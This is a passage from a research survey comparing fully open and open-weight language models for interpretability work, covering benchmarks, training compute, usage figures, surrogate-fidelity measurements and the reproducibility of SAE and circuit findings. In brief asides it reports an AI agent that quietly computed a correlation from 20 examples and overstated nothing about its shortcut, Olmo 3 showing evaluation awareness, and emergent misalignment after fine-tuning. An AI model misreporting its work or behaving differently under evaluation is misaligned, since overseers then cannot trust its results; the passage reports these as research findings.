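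Olmo trails most on GPQA, where more parameters seem to help. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, scores 64.0, which closes about two thirds of the gap. On mathematics, the gap is now negligible. OLMo 2 32B, from a year earlier, scores 0.9 on AIME 2025, though Ai2 hadn't trained it to write out long reasoning.

This comparison slightly favors Olmo, because Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, almost eight months before Olmo 3.1. Alibaba's newer Qwen3 VL 32B, which also handles images, beats Olmo on 11 of the 16 tests, including ZebraLogic by 16 points.

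The gap is wider between base models, which matter most to people who study pretraining. Ai2 sorts its base-model tests into five groups and reports an average for each. The last column below is the unweighted mean of those five averages.

| Base model | Maths | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Written answers | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 54.7 | 30.7 | 66.4 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |
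| Qwen3 8B | 67.2 | 46.1 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 21.2 | 69.0 | 76.1 | 73.1 | 55.3 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 | 89.3 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 | 86.1 | 81.6 | 69.2 |
| K2-V2 70B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 75.6 | 69.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 57.3 |

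At the small size, Olmo is more than 12 points behind Qwen3 in mathematics, code and science. The gap looks much smaller at the large size, but there Olmo is compared with the older Qwen2.5, because Alibaba never released a base model for Qwen3 32B.

Qwen2.5's low score for written answers also makes the capability gap look smaller than it is. On DROP, a reading test, Olmo leads by 27 points when the models have to write the answer, but by less than one point when they choose from a list. Qwen can evidently read the passage but does badly when it has to write the answer.

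Ai2 also set aside four tests and didn't run them on Olmo until development was over. On these, Olmo 3 32B trails Qwen2.5 32B by 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.3 on the five groups of tests that guided its development. Some of the increase comes from leaving out written answers, but I expect a researcher's own new test to show a gap nearer to 11 points than 2.

Olmo 3 7B has a higher mean benchmark score than Llama 3.1 8B, and Olmo 3 32B is within a point of Llama 3.1 70B, a model more than twice its size. The capability gap therefore doesn't apply to someone who would otherwise use Llama 3.1, as many interpretability researchers have.

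### Models that took equal compute to train

Ai2 had far less computing power to spend than Alibaba. A common approximation for the number of operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of training tokens. For the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Ai2 puts the number of tokens for Qwen3 32B at roughly six times as many, so that model took about six times the compute.

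Qwen3 8B is a fairer comparison for Olmo 3 32B. It has a quarter of the parameters, so if Alibaba trained it on as many tokens as Qwen3 32B, it took about 1.5 times as much compute as Olmo. Its mean score is 69.6, and Olmo's is 68.3. Qwen scores higher in mathematics, code and science, and Olmo scores higher in written answers. Since Qwen probably took more compute, and contamination may inflate some of its mathematics scores, Ai2 seems to get about as much out of its compute as Alibaba does. Alibaba trained a smaller model on far more text, so Qwen3 8B takes much less compute to run.

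Compute doesn't fully explain the scores, though. By the same formula, Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI Initiative trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about six times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B but scores lower in all five groups. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, taken only from permissively licensed sources and excluding websites that have opted out of AI training. Skill in most of those languages adds little to scores on tests like these. Restricting which data a model can train on may also lower its scores, though publishing the data can't.

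The comparison is cleaner among small models. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, which it presents as a successor to Pythia. Ai2 trained the suite's five base models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, using the same three-stage recipe. The release includes the data, code, logs and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart.

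The largest Olmicro averages 56.5 on Ai2's five groups of tests, close to SmolLM3 3B's 56.7, after training on less than half as many tokens (5.27 trillion versus 11.2 trillion). Hugging Face publishes SmolLM3's data too, so this result shows progress among fully open models but doesn't measure how far they trail Qwen.

When Ai2 compared models by estimated training compute, only Falcon-H1 scored higher than Olmicro with similar compute. But Ai2 could only include models whose developers publish their token counts, and it left out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. Distillation is one of the main ways to make a small model strong, so the comparison may be missing some of the strongest comparable models.

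If Ai2 hasn't changed the tests since Olmo 3, Olmicro 2.7B also scores slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which has a mean of 55.3. A researcher with one ordinary GPU can now work with a model of roughly that ability and its whole training history.

Olmicro has a different internal structure from Llama, however. Four out of five layers are recurrent, which means they keep a running summary of the text and update it with each token. The rest use full attention, which looks back at all earlier tokens. Methods that trace a behaviour to attention heads, like those in the studies of factual recall, apply only to the full-attention layers. But the design is closer to current practice than Pythia's, since Ai2 (2026) lists Qwen 3.5 among the recent models that mix the two kinds of layer.

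### The best model of each kind

The strongest fully open model of 2026 appears to be K2 Horizon, a family of six models also from the Institute of Foundation Models. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, reported the launch on 3 September. A day later, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted that the promised training data was still missing. By mid-November, Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, listed the pretraining data as released, along with the logs, the code and checkpoints from every training stage.

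The largest K2 Horizon is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 23 billion of 375 billion. Most of the largest open-weight models also use this design. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the largest version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion on each token.

The scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of models with downloadable weights, as of late November 2026. Each combines results from nine tests, many of which require the model to work as an agent.

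| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |

Kimi, the best open-weight model, scores two and a half times as high as K2 Horizon. It is more than seven times as large, but size isn't the only reason for its lead. DeepSeek's model uses fewer parameters on each token than K2 Horizon and scores 15 points more, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen scores slightly more than K2 Horizon with a fourteenth of its total parameters. This suggests that the newest Qwen has reopened the gap at equal size, which Olmo 3.1 had nearly closed on reasoning tests. Xing,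 whose institute makes K2 Horizon, reports that the family matches or beats good open models of similar size at programming and agent work, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's score.

24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) quotes an older score of 47 for K2 Horizon, also from Artificial Analysis. That score came from an earlier version of the index with different tests, so it doesn't mean that the model had caught up with Kimi.

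Artificial Analysis lists no score for Olmo 3 or Apertus, so neither can be placed on its current scale. Xu and colleagues, who have reason to present fully open models favourably, write that these models still trail their open-weight peers.

### Which gap matters for which study

Ai2 used a sixth of the tokens to train Olmo, but that efficiency doesn't help a researcher who downloads finished models for probing or steering experiments and needs a more capable one. Comparisons at equal compute are useful to researchers who plan to train their own variants, since they pay for the compute. Such comparisons also help show whether openness itself makes models worse. The evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't, and that the shortfall has more to do with budgets and choices of data.

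Memory is the practical limit for most interpretability work. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fills 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before counting any saved activations. K2 Horizon 375B needs five such GPUs, and Qwen3.8 27B fits on one. A university group with a few GPUs is therefore choosing among models of up to about 30 billion parameters. At that size, fully open models nearly match Qwen3 on competition mathematics but trail it by around 10 points on graduate-level science. They probably trail Qwen3.8 by more.

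The capability gap between the best open-weight and the best fully open models matters when only models at Kimi's level show the behaviour being studied. The case for open-weight models is strongest for such studies, but there are fewer of them than its supporters sometimes imply, because hardly anyone outside a large lab can run extensive interventions on a model that size. Overall capability scores also predict particular behaviours poorly. Olmo 3, for example, showed signs of evaluation awareness relatively often.

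### Reasoning and tool use with full data

Long reasoning is the clearest example of a behaviour that researchers once needed an open-weight model to study but can now study in a fully open one. Ai2 built Olmo 3 Think in three post-training stages (worked examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning) and published the data and checkpoints for each. A researcher can therefore look for the stage at which the model starts to check its own work, for example, and then search the data from that stage.

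Because the data is open, researchers can also see that Ai2 deliberately included written-out reasoning in mid-training, so the base model had trained on such text before post-training began. Anyone who compared only the base and final models might have credited reinforcement learning with habits the model had picked up earlier.

For research on reinforcement learning, Ai2 released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Ai2 removed training problems that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training text. This addresses the suspicion of similar overlap in Qwen, which dates from the experiments with random rewards. Reinforcement learning also works on much smaller models. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports that it raised Olmicro 2.7B from 37.4% to 77.3% on MATH-500, though the model remains weaker than some that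 concentrate on mathematics and code.

Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, lets users switch written-out reasoning on or off for each request. Switching it on raises the 8-billion-parameter version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. A researcher can run the same weights on the same problem with and without reasoning and compare the activations, which is awkward with separate reasoning models. The model also accepts images and sound, and it takes up to 262,144 tokens of input, compared with about 65,000 for Olmo 3.

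*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes AMD's mixture-of-experts reasoning model, which has a manageable 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. The report also describes checkpoints from every major training stage through to reinforcement learning.

Researchers have fewer fully open resources for studying tool use so far, but they have enough to start. The instruction data for Olmo 3 includes examples of calling outside functions, and Ai2 made the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct for tool use. On 1 December 2026, Ai2 released a 4-billion-parameter research agent that searches for information and writes up the answer. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the agent learned entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2 has released the data and code, which are enough to study how the agent learned to search. Tracing a habit back to pretraining would also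 require the data behind the model that Ai2 started from.

Among fully open model families, K2 Horizon goes furthest towards agents. Four of its six models share one pretraining collection of 22 trillion tokens, so researchers can compare model sizes on the same data. But its developers used other models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text. If a researcher traces an odd behaviour to one of those generated documents, its origin may lie in the unpublished training data of the model that produced the document.

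## Whether findings on Llama and Qwen apply to the systems people use

Apart from capability, the main argument for studying Llama and Qwen is relevance, which combines two claims. One is that people use Llama and Qwen, so a finding about Qwen is a finding about a system in use. The other is that Llama and Qwen resemble GPT, Gemini and Claude closely enough to serve as surrogates, models that researchers study to draw conclusions about a model whose internals they can't inspect. The two claims need different evidence, because Qwen could be widely used and still work quite differently from Claude.

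### How much people use Llama and Qwen

Most usage figures come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the best-known language models there. By March 2026, they had counted 942.1 million downloads of Qwen models, 476.0 million of Llama models, and, since August 2025, 14.8 million of Ai2's models. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama.

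Alibaba's own figures are much higher, at more than 3 billion downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand measured a rate of 153.6 million downloads a month in February, which would come to about 0.9 billion in six months, so Alibaba is probably counting more models or more platforms. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026. That is about half of Alibaba's figure, but still 4.7 times the number for Llama.

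Downloads are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds only one. This inflates the counts of small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of all downloads. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters has 13.4 million downloads, which puts it among the ten most downloaded models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Hardly anyone would build a product on it, so most of those downloads probably come from software tests, teaching and research.

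Traffic figures give a very different ranking. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. In early September 2026, the ten busiest models in its *LLM Rankings* included no Qwen or Llama models. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 65 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. Lambert and Brand put Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter at 37.4% in January 2025 and at zero by that August, though zero only means that no Llama model was in the monthly top ten.

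Lambert and Brand consider the usage data strongly correlated with downloads. The shift from American to Chinese models fits this view because it appears in both datasets, but the ranking of model families does not, since Qwen dominates downloads and DeepSeek dominates usage on OpenRouter.

However, OpenRouter can't count what people run on their own laptops and servers, where small Qwen models are most useful, and it leaves out cloud platforms and developers' own services. Red Hat (2026) reproduces a post reporting that Airbnb uses Qwen in production because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that on a similar service run by Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but only 14% of spending. Customers seem to use them mostly for cheap, high-volume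 work.

Qwen's clearest area of direct use is research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 scientific papers that used a single model family, 44.0% chose an open-weight one, with 22.0% choosing Qwen and 1.9% choosing Gemma. If Qwen has a hidden bias, it could affect the results of many studies.

The case for direct relevance is therefore good for Qwen and weaker for Llama. A researcher choosing by measured traffic alone would study DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most used open-weight model by that measure, but its weights would fill seven 80-gigabyte GPUs at one byte per parameter. A popular model can also have partly open data. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which comes with part of its training data, was eighth in OpenRouter's September ranking.

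### From the studied model to the one in use

A company that uses Qwen may run different weights from the ones researchers studied, for example because it fine-tuned the model on its own documents. Some mechanisms seem to survive fine-tuning, as the pattern of factual recall mostly did when DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models further. Behaviour can change much more, as emergent misalignment shows. A finding about how Qwen recalls facts is therefore more likely to hold for a company's version than a finding about how safely Qwen behaves.

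Compression also changes the weights. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. To fit a model onto a laptop, people often round the weights to 4 bits, which allow only 16 values within a block of weights. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.26 becomes 0.3. Together, these small errors shift the model's activations, so a probe or SAE trained on the original model gets slightly different inputs when applied to the compressed one.

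Most people who run a compressed Qwen get it from someone other than Alibaba. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's August report, reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team published 54 of them. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions from their count of derivatives, and so from the 69% share.

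Newer versions also replace the models researchers studied. In early September, two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash were among OpenRouter's five busiest models, and by late November two versions of V4.1 Flash held the top two places. Downloads change more slowly. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A study of an older Qwen may therefore still apply to the models people have on their own machines, but its results may not carry over to the next release. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning that made Qwen3 misbehave had almost no effect on Qwen3.8.

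Researchers can download a popular fine-tuned or compressed version of an open-weight model and check whether a finding still holds by running the same probe or intervention on it. This is far less work than the original study, but it isn't possible for a version that a company keeps on its own servers. The same applies to fully open models, which users also fine-tune and compress.

### Measuring how well one model stands in for another

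Researchers who use Llama or Qwen as a surrogate for a closed model have usually assumed that the two are similar enough. In June 2026, a team at Meta proposed a way to measure this. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models:

- Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick
- Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters
- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1
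- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

They used four tests with fixed answers. In BoolQ, the model gets a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. RACE has multiple-choice reading questions with four options. In ANLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In WinoGrande, it fills a blank with one of two words.

The method has to work from outside, because the providers of GPT and Gemini reveal only the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. For a BoolQ prompt x, Chlenski and colleagues calculate the log-odds

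ℓ(x) = log P("true" | x) − log P("false" | x)

If "true" has a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, the log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. A negative number means that the model gives "false" the higher probability.

Log-odds also carry some information about the model's internals. Let z be the list of activations after the last layer. The model calculates the log-probability of a token t as z · u_t − C, where u_t is a fixed list of weights for that token and C is the same for all tokens. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes C:

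ℓ(x) = z · (u_true − u_false)

The log-odds measure how far the final activations point in the direction that separates "true" from "false". An outsider can calculate them without having z.

To measure how well a surrogate S predicts the answers of a target T, the researchers compare their log-odds over all prompts:

prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)

where r is the ordinary correlation coefficient. They then test whether the two models rely on the same parts of the prompt. They delete one sentence i at a time, which is called leave-one-out ablation, and record the change:

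Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

This change is the sentence's attribution. Suppose a passage mentions that a mountain road is closed from November to April, and the question is whether people can drive on it in January. If the log-odds are −3 with the whole passage and −0.5 without that sentence, its attribution is −2.5, which means that it pushed the model strongly towards "false". Comparing the attributions of both models gives

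attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)

On BoolQ this covered 27,516 sentences from 3,270 prompts, including the instructions and the question as well as the passage.

### How much a surrogate reveals

Between open and closed models, the median r² on BoolQ was .669 for predictions and .404 for attributions. An r² of .404 means that the best linear prediction based on the surrogate's attributions explains about 40% of the variance in the target's attributions, not that 40% of the surrogate's explanations are right.

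The surrogate explains about 40% of the variance in the target's attributions, but because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error is only about 23% smaller (1 − √0.596) than if the researcher always guessed the target's average attribution. For predictions, the reduction is about 42%.

Random variation in the closed models explains very little of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and estimated that r² would be at least .913 if noise were the only source of disagreement. They also estimated that agreement between two models would be .175 if it depended only on a sentence's role in the prompt and each model's answer, so the models share some sensitivity to what the sentences mean.

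The gap between predictions and attributions appeared in most comparisons. The table gives medians. Its first two columns of figures cover all pairs of models, the third covers pairs of open models, and the last shows how well an open model's attention predicts another model's attributions.

| Test | Predictions | Attributions | Attention | Attention as a predictor of attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
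| BoolQ, deleting sentences | .718 | .451 | .904 | .002 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | .719 | .168 | .801 | .002 |
| WinoGrande | .224 | .152 | .852 | .018 |
| ANLI, round 3 | .520 | .291 | .950 | .015 |
| RACE | .791 | .334 | .905 | .044 |

For ANLI and RACE, which have more than two possible answers, the researchers used a related measure, so those rows are not directly comparable with the others.

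Judging a surrogate by its internals can mislead, because two models can attend to the same words and use them differently. Attention patterns measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a prompt. These patterns are almost the same across the open models, but they barely predict which sentences push another model towards "true" or "false", partly because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push in either direction. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of each sentence's effect, the r² on BoolQ rose from .002 to .199, which is still low.

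The study overstates its main finding, that models often agree on the answer but disagree on why. Any two competent models give high log-odds when the right answer is "true" and low ones when it is "false", and this alone raises prediction fidelity. Among questions whose answer is "true", the median fidelities were much closer, at .498 for predictions and .428 for attributions. When the researchers kept only the questions that both models got right, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. The attribution scores are still low, but the comparison with predictions makes them look worse than they are.

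A surrogate can also be much better on some prompts than on others. Qwen2.5 14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time. Chance would give 29%, and picking a sentence by its word overlap would give 63%. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer gave no indication of when to trust it.

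### What the study leaves open

All four tests ask models to choose among fixed answers, whereas people mostly use these systems to write text, code or long chains of reasoning. Deleting a sentence from the input shows which evidence a model relies on, but not which heads or MLPs process it. Two models could therefore have the same attributions and different circuits, or the reverse, so low attribution fidelity doesn't prove that a circuit from Llama is absent from GPT-4o.

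Chlenski and colleagues ran five models themselves and count as "closed" the six they reached through hosted services, but three of those six are Llama models. Half of the 30 open-to-closed pairs therefore have a Llama model as the target, so the medians of .669 and .404 don't measure only how well open models predict GPT and Gemini. The study includes no Claude or GPT-5 models because those don't give users any log-probabilities. The researchers also had to drop cases where a hosted model gave one answer such a high probability that the other was missing from its list of likely tokens.

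The study didn't include a fully open family, so it gives no evidence that Llama or Qwen is a better surrogate than OLMo. Belonging to a popular family also doesn't guarantee that a model is a good surrogate, since the smallest Qwen agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

### Whether mechanisms recur across models

Researchers who study small or open models often answer that exact agreement isn't necessary, because different networks learn the same basic mechanisms. Barez and colleagues list this idea, called universality, among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs", it makes "Dursley" more likely. Researchers have found induction heads in transformers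 of many sizes.

Recent evidence suggests that some findings recur across models at a coarse level. Chlenski and colleagues read off a provisional answer at every layer of the five open models they ran themselves. In all five, prompts with true and false answers separated almost entirely in the second half of the layers. Merullo and colleagues' regression for estimating term frequencies also worked on a second model with different training data, so the relation between frequency and linear structure must have been similar in both.

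Finer details vary more between models. Choe and colleagues found the strongest counterexample, a difference in factual recall between GPT-style models and Qwen. Yan and colleagues also found no equivalent in Llama of Qwen's apparent trigger for memorised answers, possibly because Llama had memorised few of them.

Even closely related models can respond differently to the same change in instructions. Chlenski and colleagues rewrote the instructions in ten ways and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely (.840), but the shifts hardly agreed at all (.095). Chlenski and colleagues also suspect that SAE features will transfer poorly between models, because SAEs trained with different seeds often learn different features.

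Low agreement of this kind doesn't refute universality. Two models could use the same general procedure and still give different weight to a particular sentence. Chlenski and colleagues warn against inferring a deep difference from a low score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists work on a broader range of models and model families among the field's unsolved problems, and two years of further results haven't settled the matter.

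If different models learn the same mechanisms, as the universality hypothesis holds, the case for studying Llama and Qwen is weaker. When a mechanism occurs in nearly every transformer, researchers can study it in OLMo and use the checkpoints to see how it forms. Findings about a mechanism that occurs only in Qwen don't apply to Gemini. Popular open-weight models are therefore better stand-ins for closed models only when studying mechanisms that they share with closed models and that fully open models lack.

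Greater capability might produce such mechanisms. In the BoolQ experiment, median attribution fidelity was .521 between two hosted models and .404 between a hosted model and one of the five smaller models that the team ran itself. Most of the hosted pairs come from different families, so family resemblance doesn't explain the difference. Size or ability may explain it, which would be a reason to prefer a 70-billion-parameter Llama to Pythia, but not to Olmo 3 32B, whose base model scores about as well as Llama 3.1 70B.

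Running Olmo 3 through the procedure Chlenski and colleagues used would show whether it predicts GPT-4o's attributions as well as Qwen does. They have published their code and results, and scoring four models on one benchmark by deleting sentences took them two to four hours on a single GPU.

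## What it takes to reproduce a result

A researcher who doubts the surrogate study by Chlenski and colleagues could check it in three ways. Rerunning their code on the same Llama and Qwen models would show whether the published figures are right. Running it on Olmo 3 would show whether the pattern holds for a model they didn't test. Retraining one of the models from a new seed would show how much of the result was luck. People call all three "reproduction", but they require different materials to be released.

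| Kind of reproduction | What changes | What it takes | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | Nothing | The same weights, analysis code, prompts and settings | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | The model | The weights of a second model | Yes | Yes, including other checkpoints and sizes trained on the same text |
| Retraining | The seed, the data or the architecture | Training data, training code and enough GPUs | No | Yes, if somebody can pay for it |

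Llama is therefore as good as OLMo for a rerun, and only slightly worse for a transfer.

### Rerunning an analysis on the same weights

Results from closed models are often hard to reproduce because providers change and retire the models. Downloaded weights avoid that problem, but reruns still often go wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Human researchers had written 10 of the projects and AI agents the other 20. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility problem.

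The standard was strict, since a project had to pass each check in three separate runs, and one check was for needlessly repeated code. But some faults were serious. One human-written project lacked the code for its probes and for its tests against attacks, and another included a notebook that wouldn't open. An AI agent calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without saying so, and reported 0.66 when the full set gave 0.72. Human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project to find such faults, and often more than three hours for a human-written project.

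Unrecorded settings are harder to spot than missing files. Michaelov and colleagues point out that much of the software for running open-weight models picks the next token partly at random by default. Two people can therefore run the same weights on the same prompt and get different text. Settings like these caused the dispute over Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500.

The analysis itself may depend on a random seed. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares disabling a chosen set of attention heads in Pythia 1B with a control that disables randomly chosen heads from the same layers. One random draw gave a control score of 36.05%, while eight further draws averaged 8%. In OLMo 1B, scores for the same control stayed within a range of about 1 percentage point. Repeating the Pythia control with a different draw would probably have given a very different score.

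A developer can replace a model's weights under the same name or take them down, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model. A saved copy helps other people only if the licence lets researchers share it.

A model's licence affects how easily others can reproduce a result. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses Pythia models, whose Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the weights, so a researcher can publish the exact files alongside a paper. Anyone rerunning a Llama or Gemma study has to accept the developer's terms first, and the original researchers must check whether they may share the weights or a version they have fine-tuned. Test material can be restricted too. Trott ran Pythia on a collection of stories licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company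 might have to repeat the analysis on different text.

### Sparse autoencoders that change with the seed

Some analyses, such as SAE studies, involve training. A researcher who reruns an SAE study can load the published SAE and get the same features. Training a new SAE may produce different features, because training starts from random weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and text, with only the seed changed. Each feature in an SAE has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired every feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as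 shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the directions are identical, 0 that they are unrelated).

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The Llama SAEs had four times as many features, and larger SAEs tend to agree less, so the gap doesn't show that Pythia is easier to reproduce. The Pythia result matters more for choosing a model because Paulo and Belrose trained those SAEs on Pythia's own pretraining text, which nobody outside Meta can do for Llama, and most of the features still depended on the seed.

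Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often foreign ones. A second researcher using a different SAE could therefore fail to find the court feature without making a mistake.

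More training data makes the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) easier to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features had a close match in the larger run, and with 50 million tokens, 29% did. But even the 5-million-token SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token one. A new SAE can therefore do well on the standard reconstruction test and still consist mostly of different features. The paper also cites later work in which the features that varied with the seed contributed little to reconstruction, so failing to reproduce features may matter less than the percentages suggest.

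Researchers using any model can reduce the risk of irreproducible results by publishing the SAE with the paper and checking that important features also appear in a second SAE. Training another SAE takes far less compute than training another language model.

### Repeating a finding on another model

In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They called this a competition of mechanisms, and found that a few attention heads largely determined the outcome in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on both models and then tried it on Llama 3.1 8B.

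The original code was spread over several versions, and Dotsinski and colleagues had to change many of the scripts to make them work for the rerun. Ortu and colleagues had also stated that each model completed all its prompts correctly when the false sentence was left out, but Pythia did so for 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts and GPT-2 for only 5,179 of its 10,000. So Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts again before they went on.

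Most of the findings then held on the original two models. Attention modules mattered more than MLPs, a few heads in the later layers accounted for most of the effect, and the heads that favoured the fact did so by suppressing the copied word. But in Pythia, neither the new results nor the original ones supported Ortu and colleagues' claim that the factual information is located at the subject ("iPhone").

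Llama also showed a competition between copying and recall, but Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find a small group of heads that controlled it. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. In Llama, similar interventions raised it only from 15% to 22%.

They consider that Llama may spread the work over more heads, or that their method may miss the relevant ones. The method reads off a provisional answer at each layer, and its results for Llama were odd. The first 15 layers seemed to contribute almost nothing, and the last layer accounted for about half of the final score. Size probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because Pythia 6.9B is almost as large as Llama 3.1 8B. They also differ in architecture and training data, and comparing the finished weights can't separate the effects of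 the two.

The prompts mattered as much as the model. More than half of the prompts in the original GPT-2 set were about vehicles or electronics, and the names of these products often include the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, the same intervention on GPT-2 did not make the factual answer win. Rephrasing the second sentence as a question, without any intervention, raised the share of factual answers to 49.8%, slightly more than changing the two heads did.

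*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in work that included Qwen2.5-7B. Circuits found with one version of a task often failed on another version of the same task. The median overlap between two circuits' most important connections (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.45 when each circuit failed on the other's version and 0.54 when each worked on it. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits do the same job. A researcher whose finding fails on a second model should first try other prompts on the original model.

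Dotsinski and colleagues needed 57 hours on a single GPU for their final results and another 40.5 hours for tests and failed runs. They used no part of Pythia except its weights, so the study would have been no harder if Pythia's training data had been secret.

### The same algorithm in different heads

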